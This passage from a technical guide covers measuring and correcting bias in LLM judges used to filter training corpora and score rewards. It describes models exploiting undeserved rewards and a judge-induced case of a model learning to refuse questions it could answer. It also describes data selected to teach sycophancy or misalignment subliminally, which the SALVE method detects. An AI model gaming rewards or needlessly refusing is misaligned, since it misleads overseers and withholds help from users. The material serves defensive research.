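Another version of the analysis added squares and products of the ratings. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the ratings left 26% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained. The figure was 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% with reasoning on and around 90% with it off.

The unexplained part could be random or depend on a feature the rubric doesn't mention. It may also include legitimate judgment, because the prompt asked judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of question. The test therefore doesn't establish that a judge is biased, but the developer can check whether length or polish predicts the unexplained part.

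A low figure doesn't prove accuracy either, since polish could raise all five ratings at once. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, which suggests the judges mostly rated a single overall impression. Sunkavalli had judges score each essay criterion in a separate call, which roughly halved the excess correlation between criteria.

### Compare with reference labels

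With reference labels, the developer can calculate the error on each document by subtracting the label from the judge's score. The average error estimates the constant offset. A regression then shows which side features predict the rest:

*error = constant + a × polish + b × length + c × fiction + remainder*

If *a* is clearly above zero, the judge overrates polished documents compared with the labels. A second regression, with the squared remainder as the outcome, shows whether the judge is less consistent on some kinds of document, such as long ones.

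Small biases require many labels. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference in average error between two groups (80% power). With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed is:

*documents per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 880*

Detecting a difference half as large would require four times this number. Under the same assumptions, the 511 documents that Ali and colleagues had people label would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more.

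The measure of agreement also has to match how the developer will use the scores. Gemma-3-27B was among the worst judges at assigning the exact quality level, but it ranked documents well, and Ali and colleagues needed good rankings because they set their thresholds by percentile.

### A worked audit

Suppose the developer pays readers to label 1,800 of the stories about AI systems, 900 polished and 900 plain, chosen at random within each group. The judge has also scored each story. Suppose also that the stories' true honesty has a standard deviation of 2 points, that the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and, for now, that the labels are perfect.

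The judge scores the polished stories 0.7 points too low on average and the plain ones 1.1 points too low. The constant offset is therefore −0.9, and polished stories have an advantage of 0.4 points. The standard error of this difference is 1.5 × √(2 ÷ 900), or about 0.07, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 labels per group, the developer would have missed a difference of this size about half the time.

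The polished stories are also one standard deviation longer on average. With both features in the regression, polish adds only 0.1 points and each standard deviation of length adds 0.3, so length accounts for the other 0.3 points of the polished stories' advantage. An editing test could confirm this by lengthening stories without polishing them.

Combining these results with the repeated runs and a test of several wordings gives a breakdown of the judge's error variance:

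| Source of error | Variance | Share of error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between runs | 0.36 | 16% |
| Differences between wordings | 0.25 | 11% |
| Length and polish | 0.11 | 5% |
| Repeatable error with no known cause | 1.53 | 68% |

Length and polish account for only 5% of the error variance, but they noticeably affect which stories are selected. If the developer keeps the top 10% of stories, the polished share rises from 50% to about 57%. Even a 0.2-point advantage for polished stories would raise it to about 53.5%.

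The largest part of the error has no known cause. It could be a one-off error on each story, which would cancel across the corpus, or it could depend on features that nobody measured. Reading the 50 stories with the largest errors in each direction may suggest what those features are. The developer should check any suspected feature on fresh labels, because out of 20 features that have no effect, an average of one will pass the 5% test by chance.

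### Errors in the labels

Human labels also contain errors. If these errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the audit needs about 1,280 documents per group instead of 880 to find a 0.2-point difference. If readers also overrate polish, the audit measures only how much more the judge overrates it. To check for this, the developer could show the polished version of a story to some readers and the plain version to others.

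Random label errors can also make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose a story deserves a 5, but a reader gives it a 3. If the developer groups stories by label, this story falls in the low-quality group, where an accurate judge appears to overrate it by 2 points. Labels that are too high have the opposite effect, so the judge will seem to overrate weak stories and underrate strong ones.

The Brazilian essays showed such a pattern, with judges scoring the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. The English essays had two independent human ratings, so to rule out this false pattern, Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one rating and measured the judges' errors against the other. This check produced the earlier finding that judges were harsher on strong essays in only two of the four sets.

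In reinforcement learning, labels also go out of date because the model's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a run with a weak medical judge in which the share of errors among criteria newly marked as met grew from 39% to 65%.

### Compare kept with dropped documents

All these tests use samples, but the developer can also compare everything the filter kept with everything it dropped, by length, genre, dialect and thousands of word frequencies. The comparison also reflects errors from the distilled classifier, which tests of the judge alone would miss.

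A rise in the polished share from 50% to 57% is too large to be chance when a million documents are kept. But the comparison does not show whether the rise is a mistake, because honest stories may be more polished on average.

If the tenth of the 1,800 labelled stories that the reference labels rate most honest is also 57% polished, the filter is working as intended. If it is 50% polished, the judge's scores are probably biased towards polish or something that accompanies it. However, that tenth is only 180 stories, so its polished share has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. The regression gives a more precise answer because it uses all the labels.

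### Train small models on differently scored data

A filter's agreement with people may not predict how useful its selected data will be. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a testbed for comparing ways of building training sets, asked 16 AI graduate students and professors which of 499 web documents would be useful for training a language model. Each document was judged by three of them, with an average agreement of 71%. *DataComp-LM* then compared several filters with the majority votes.

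AskLLM, which prompts a language model to rate a document's suitability for training, matched the human votes more closely than any other filter. Given one document that people had accepted and one they had rejected, it ranked the accepted one higher about 82% of the time. Simple classifiers based on words and word pairs did so about 73% of the time. But a model with 1 billion parameters trained on AskLLM's selection scored about 28.5 on a set of 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Several models trained on the simple classifiers' selections scored above 31.

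The best and worst simple classifiers agreed with people about equally often, but the models trained on the documents they selected performed differently. The researchers suggest that people may choose documents that are too similar to one another. This result is less worrying for honesty scores, because the annotators were predicting which documents would improve a model's test results, whereas readers who label stories for honesty judge honesty directly.

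In reinforcement learning, a scorer's accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well it trains a model. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier far more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the trained model's results by only 0.8 points. In another case, a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better models.

The most direct test is therefore to train small models on differently selected data. For the honesty filter, the developer could train one model on the judge's selection, a second on the same amount of randomly chosen text, and a third on a selection rebalanced to match the corpus's original mixture of lengths and styles. If the first model writes more polished text than the second but the third does not, the filter's preference for length and polish probably caused the difference. Wettig and colleagues used a similar approach to separate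 the effect of a filter's topic mixture from the effect of its choices within each topic.

Training results also vary by chance, so each dataset needs several runs with different random starting points. *DataComp-LM* could not explore this variation sufficiently, but it found that three datasets kept the same ranking under five different training settings. In that comparison, models trained on the worst dataset scored 22 to 24, and those trained on the best scored 26 to 30.

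Besides often missing rare material, small models show only the effects that the developer measures.

### Recover a hidden trait from the selected data

A bias may be too faint or unusual for anyone to think of measuring it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents SALVE, a method that searches for a written instruction with much the same effect on a model as training on the selected data.

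Without changing the model's weights, SALVE tunes a block of numbers that sits where the model's standing instructions would normally go, until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible. It then prompts the model to put these tuned instructions into words. Since the first answer is often generic, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best help the model predict a sample of the data.

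In one test, researchers told a model to love a certain animal and had it write 10,000 number sequences. From the numbers alone, SALVE recovered a text that named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. A related method did so in 17. Methods that adjust the text without first tuning such numbers never did.

The researchers also tested filtered data. They used logit-linear selection, the method for choosing examples that lean slightly towards a trait, to pick 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs to teach either sycophancy or misalignment. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models. One LLM read each recovered text and predicted how training would change the model's behaviour, and another checked whether any prediction matched the trait. For almost every model, at least one run produced a text that revealed the trait. When the pairs were chosen at random, SALVE almost always produced generic texts.

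The recovered text can include invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in one text about sycophancy. SALVE also found the animal in datasets that barely changed the models trained on them, so finding a trait in a dataset does not prove that training on that dataset will pass it on.

The researchers tested only datasets they had built to teach a trait, and they warn that a single text may capture only the strongest effect. For an honesty filter, the recovered text would probably be something like "write about honest AI systems". To look for an accidental bias, a developer could take two judges' selections that readers find equally honest, run SALVE on each, and compare the recovered texts.

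## How to reduce each kind of error and where to spend effort first

Averaging several scores of the same document reduces only the part of the error that differs from one score to the next. If that part is independent between scores, then:

*remaining error variance = systematic variance + random variance ÷ number of scores*

Suppose the systematic variance is 0.25 and the random variance is 1. A single score has an error variance of 1.25, and the average of four has 0.5. Half of that 0.5 is systematic, so averaging more scores can't remove it. Sixteen scores would take four times as much compute as four and only reduce the error variance to about 0.31.

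Averaging scores cannot remove an error they all share, even if it is a misreading of a single story that the judge repeats in every run. In the worked audit, the judge's total error variance was 2.25, of which only 0.36 came from differences between runs, so averaging four runs would lower the total to 1.98. Wording the prompt differently in each of the four runs would lower it to 1.79, because the errors due to wording would also partly cancel.

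If a distilled classifier will learn from the scores, using extra calls to score new documents probably helps more than rescoring the same ones. Scoring 400,000 stories once costs as much as scoring 100,000 four times, but the classifier would train on about 160 submarine stories instead of 40, and it averages out some of the noise across similar stories. Similarly, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) prove in *CyclicJudge* that, for a fixed number of model answers, a benchmark's average score is most precise when every answer is to a different question.

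### Removing the effect of a side feature

The simplest way to correct for a known side feature is to group documents by that feature and rank them within each group. The developer keeps the top-scoring 10% of the polished stories and the top-scoring 10% of the plain ones, so the polished share stays at 50% instead of rising to 57%. This requires no honesty labels, only an easy way to sort every document into a group.

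Equal quotas can make the selection worse if the groups really do differ in quality. Suppose a judge that makes no errors scores a corpus in which polished stories are, on average, one standard deviation more honest than plain ones. Polished stories would make up 87% of the top 10% overall. Equal quotas would reduce that share to 50% and lower the average honesty of the kept stories by 0.2 standard deviations.

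Regression can avoid this if the developer has reference labels. The audit found that the judge scored about a point too low overall but gave 0.1 points extra for polish and 0.3 for each standard deviation of length. The correction reverses those errors:

*corrected score = score + 0.95 − 0.1 × polish − 0.3 × length*

Here polish is 1 or 0, and length is measured in standard deviations from the average. Any real difference in honesty between long and short stories remains, because the regression predicted the judge's error rather than its score.

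Without labels, a developer can only regress the score on length, and subtracting that trend removes real quality along with the error. If each standard deviation of length goes with 0.3 points of real honesty and 0.3 points of error, the slope is 0.6, and subtracting it penalises long stories for being more honest. *CARE* (2026) combines several judges' scores while estimating hidden factors that influence them all, then checks whether those factors track length, style or readability. If polish and honesty go together in a corpus, separating them still requires labels or strong assumptions.

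### Reference labels and new rubrics

Labels can also correct a judge's scores directly, without a list of side features. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, used regression on five human-labelled datasets to model each judge's bias. This cut the largest error in its estimates of model quality to 1.2%, about half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

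The labels are expensive, and a correction may not work on other kinds of text. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a GPT-4o judge checked whether AI agents had completed web tasks. It wrongly accepted 4.7% of one agent's failures and 17.9% of another's, so a correction based on the average would have been wrong for both. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of five judges on general conversation and one of the harshest on mental health support.

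Small differences of this kind can reverse a conclusion. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system passes 2 percentage points more tasks than the old one. If the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise the new version's successes, the measured change is −0.25 points, and judging more tasks would make that figure more precise without correcting it.

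Rewriting the rubric takes less effort, at least until the developer has to rescore the sample and retrain the classifier. It works best when the judge misinterprets a criterion. If the honesty judge marks down a hospital assistant for keeping a patient's diagnosis private, adding a sentence about confidentiality may fix the problem. A general instruction to be careful is less useful. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave more weight to a stray punctuation mark than to a three-year commercial commitment. In another case, a judge identified a program's error handling but counted it in the program's favor when it should have counted against it. The paper argues that telling such a judge to pay attention doesn't help, because the error is in how it values the feature.

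Each revision can also create a new bias, or fit the quirks of the labelled stories used to test it, so the developer needs fresh labels to test the final version. For bias from formatting, it may be easier to strip headings and bullet points from every document before the judge scores it.

### Mixing judges and assigning them at random

A panel of judges multiplies the cost, and their shared errors limit the benefit. Kohli tried weighting nine judges by accuracy and estimating their individual error patterns. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges. The first five judges supplied 90% of the panel's independent information.

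Random assignment lets a developer use several judges without making more calls. Each document still gets one score, but from a judge picked at random, and the prompt wording can be picked at random too. Suppose five judges overrate polished stories by 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 points. If one judge scores the whole corpus, polished stories gain between 0 and 0.9 points, depending on which judge the developer chose. Under random assignment they gain 0.4 points on average, and the differences between the judges become random error.

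Random assignment can't reduce the remaining 0.4 points, which are the panel's average preference for polish. If all five judges overrated polish by 0.4, assigning them at random would change nothing. If an audit has already identified the judge with no preference for polish, using that judge alone is better, so random assignment is most useful against biases that nobody has measured.

Splitting the corpus among several judges adds noise, since some judges are stricter than others. But each judge scores a random sample of the same corpus, so any difference between their average scores reflects strictness, and the developer can subtract it. This correction needs no human labels, and with 20,000 stories per judge it is very precise. A classifier trained on the mixed scores will then average out much of the remaining noise.

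Zhu and colleagues use the judges in strict rotation instead of picking them at random, so that each scores the same number of items. On a benchmark with five calls per question, rotation had 27% to 40% less variance than random assignment. In a corpus of millions, random assignment would give the judges nearly equal shares anyway, so the order of the documents matters more. If the corpus is sorted by website, the developer must shuffle it before rotating the judges, or a judge's severity may correlate with topic.

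### Adding noise on purpose

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, borrow an idea from data privacy. They change a text in small ways that should not affect its score, such as reformatting it, and measure how much the judge's scores move. They then shrink all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. This guarantees that such changes will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings, depending on the judge and the type of bias.

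The guarantee covers only biases that the developer has measured, or others whose effects are no larger. It comes mainly from the shrinking. The theorem allows any amount of noise up to a maximum, and less noise gives more accurate scores.

Shrinking every score by the same factor can stop people from reading too much into small differences on a leaderboard, but it does little for a training corpus because the top 10% stays the same. Noise weakens the selection for quality as much as the selection for the side feature. For example, selecting the top 10% by Judge B's score, which is quality plus polish, shifts average quality and average polish by 1.24 standard deviations each. Adding noise with a variance of 2 would reduce both shifts to 0.88.

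### How well ready-made corrections work

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt, on five judges between April and June 2025. Each judge picked the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. Soumik measured bias with two kinds of pairs. In the first, both answers had the same content, but one was formatted with headings and bullet points and the other was in plain prose. In the second, one answer was padded to make it longer. A score of +1 means the judge always preferred the formatted or longer answer, and −1 means it never did.

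The strongest strategy on ordinary questions combined several others. The judge rated five criteria and reasoned step by step, then did so again with the answers in the opposite order, and the result was a tie if the verdicts differed. The last two columns show agreement with human verdicts on 400 pairs:

| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length | Plain prompt | Combined strategy |
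|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

The preference for formatting was far larger than the preference for whichever answer came first, which was at most 0.04. Two human readers chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on a sample of the pairs, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Claude always preferred formatting in answers about mathematics but had no preference in creative writing, so a corpus of stories might be largely free of this bias, while a mixed corpus is not.

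Three judges preferred longer answers, and Claude leaned towards shorter ones. With only 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 could be chance, but the gap between it and Llama's +0.44 is too large to be chance. A length correction estimated for one judge could therefore make another judge's scores worse.

The combined strategy clearly helped Claude and Gemini Flash and did almost nothing for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o. The combined strategy lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% on a set of 200 trick questions, where one answer is clearly better but the other looks more appealing. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's preference for formatting from 0.68 to 0.49, but raised GPT-4o's preference for length from −0.04 to +0.26. No strategy reduced the length bias of every judge.

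Another correction deals with favourite numbers. LLMs pick some numbers more often than others, whatever the text. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure this by describing the scoring task to the judge but then asking for a random number on its scale. They use the answers to adjust the probability of each score:

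*corrected probability ∝ original probability × (even share ÷ observed share)^λ*

On a scale from 0 to 4, the even share is 20%. If the judge picks 3 in 40% of its random draws and λ is 1, the correction halves the weight on 3, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The developer chooses λ using some labelled examples. The developer also needs access to the judge's probabilities, which rules out some commercial models.

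Across five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the correction raised the average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.62 to 0.72 on sentence similarity. Most of that gain came from Llama, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four gained about 0.02 on average. The correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and barely changed for the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On that last task, most of the judges gave nearly everything a 3. They didn't favour 3 in random draws, so the correction made it even more likely.

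Like most tests of such corrections, both studies scored answers, summaries or sentence pairs rather than training documents. Neither trained a model on the corrected scores, so it is unclear how much the corrections would improve a trained model.

### Where to start for each use

Extra model calls usually cost less than extra human labels. Scoring 100,000 stories four times instead of once takes 300,000 extra calls, or roughly $300 to $4,500 at the $0.001 to $0.015 per comparison that Soumik reports. Labelling 1,800 stories for an audit, at ten minutes each, takes 300 hours of human work. Whether to spend the money on calls or labels depends on how the developer will use the scores.

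To tilt a corpus towards a quality, the developer should start with the audit and correct any side feature that would matter in the trained model, even if it accounts for only a few percent of the error variance. Assigning prompt wordings and judges at random takes almost no extra effort and is worth doing from the start. Repeated scoring is worth doing if the audit shows that runs and wordings cause much of the error, because it then strengthens the selection for the quality.

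When a filter is meant to remove rare content, random error deserves attention early because every missed document matters. Besides lowering the threshold, the developer can rescore doubtful documents. In the earlier example, a threshold of 6 missed 2,300 unwanted documents and removed 225,000 good ones. The developer could instead take three more scores for each of the 1.7 million documents that first score 5 or more, and remove those that average at least 6. If the errors are independent, the filter would then miss only about 140 unwanted documents and remove about 300 good ones.

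If the judge wrongly scores every document in a genre at 4, rescoring will not reveal the error. The developer should look for such errors by having people read samples from each genre, including documents with low scores. A second stage that can only clear flagged documents may clear the wrong ones, as may have happened when Chen and colleagues added a prompted judge to their filter.

When weighting documents by score, the developer should correct the scores before applying the exponential formula, because the formula turns an advantage in points into a multiple. The 0.4-point advantage of polished stories gives them about 1.5 times the weight if β is 1 point, but only 1.14 times if β is 3. After the corrections, the developer should move noisy scores towards the average. If the effective sample size is still too small, the developer can average more scores or raise β.

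**Rewarding a model's own output.** The most urgent errors to fix are undeserved rewards that the model can learn to get at will. Averaging scores is less urgent, because moderate random errors mostly cancel over many training steps. If several judges take turns, one judge should score all the answers to a given question, so that subtracting those answers' average score during training removes the effect of that judge's severity.

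Wrong rejections also need checking when the model can easily avoid answering. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Correct answers to these questions therefore earned about 0.08 on average, and one of the models, Llama, learned to say "I don't know" instead. On new questions, it did so for 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known, but it still named the capitals of present-day countries.

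In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic rejections only delayed learning, because the model could avoid them by writing its answers differently. But this judge would reject "Belgrade" however it was worded, and a majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers. When a judge instead wrongly rewarded scattered answers, the model memorised each one for its own question and carried almost nothing over to new questions.

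Yue and Vance recommend having the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and counting the rejections by kind of question, before training begins. After training, the developer should also count refusals by kind of question, because overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate hardly revealed the loss. Their questions all had short factual answers, and a single attempt on a different refusal task was inconclusive. For stories scored on honesty, the nearest equivalent would be to check whether the judge rejects nearly every good story of one kind, such as those in which an AI keeps a confidence.
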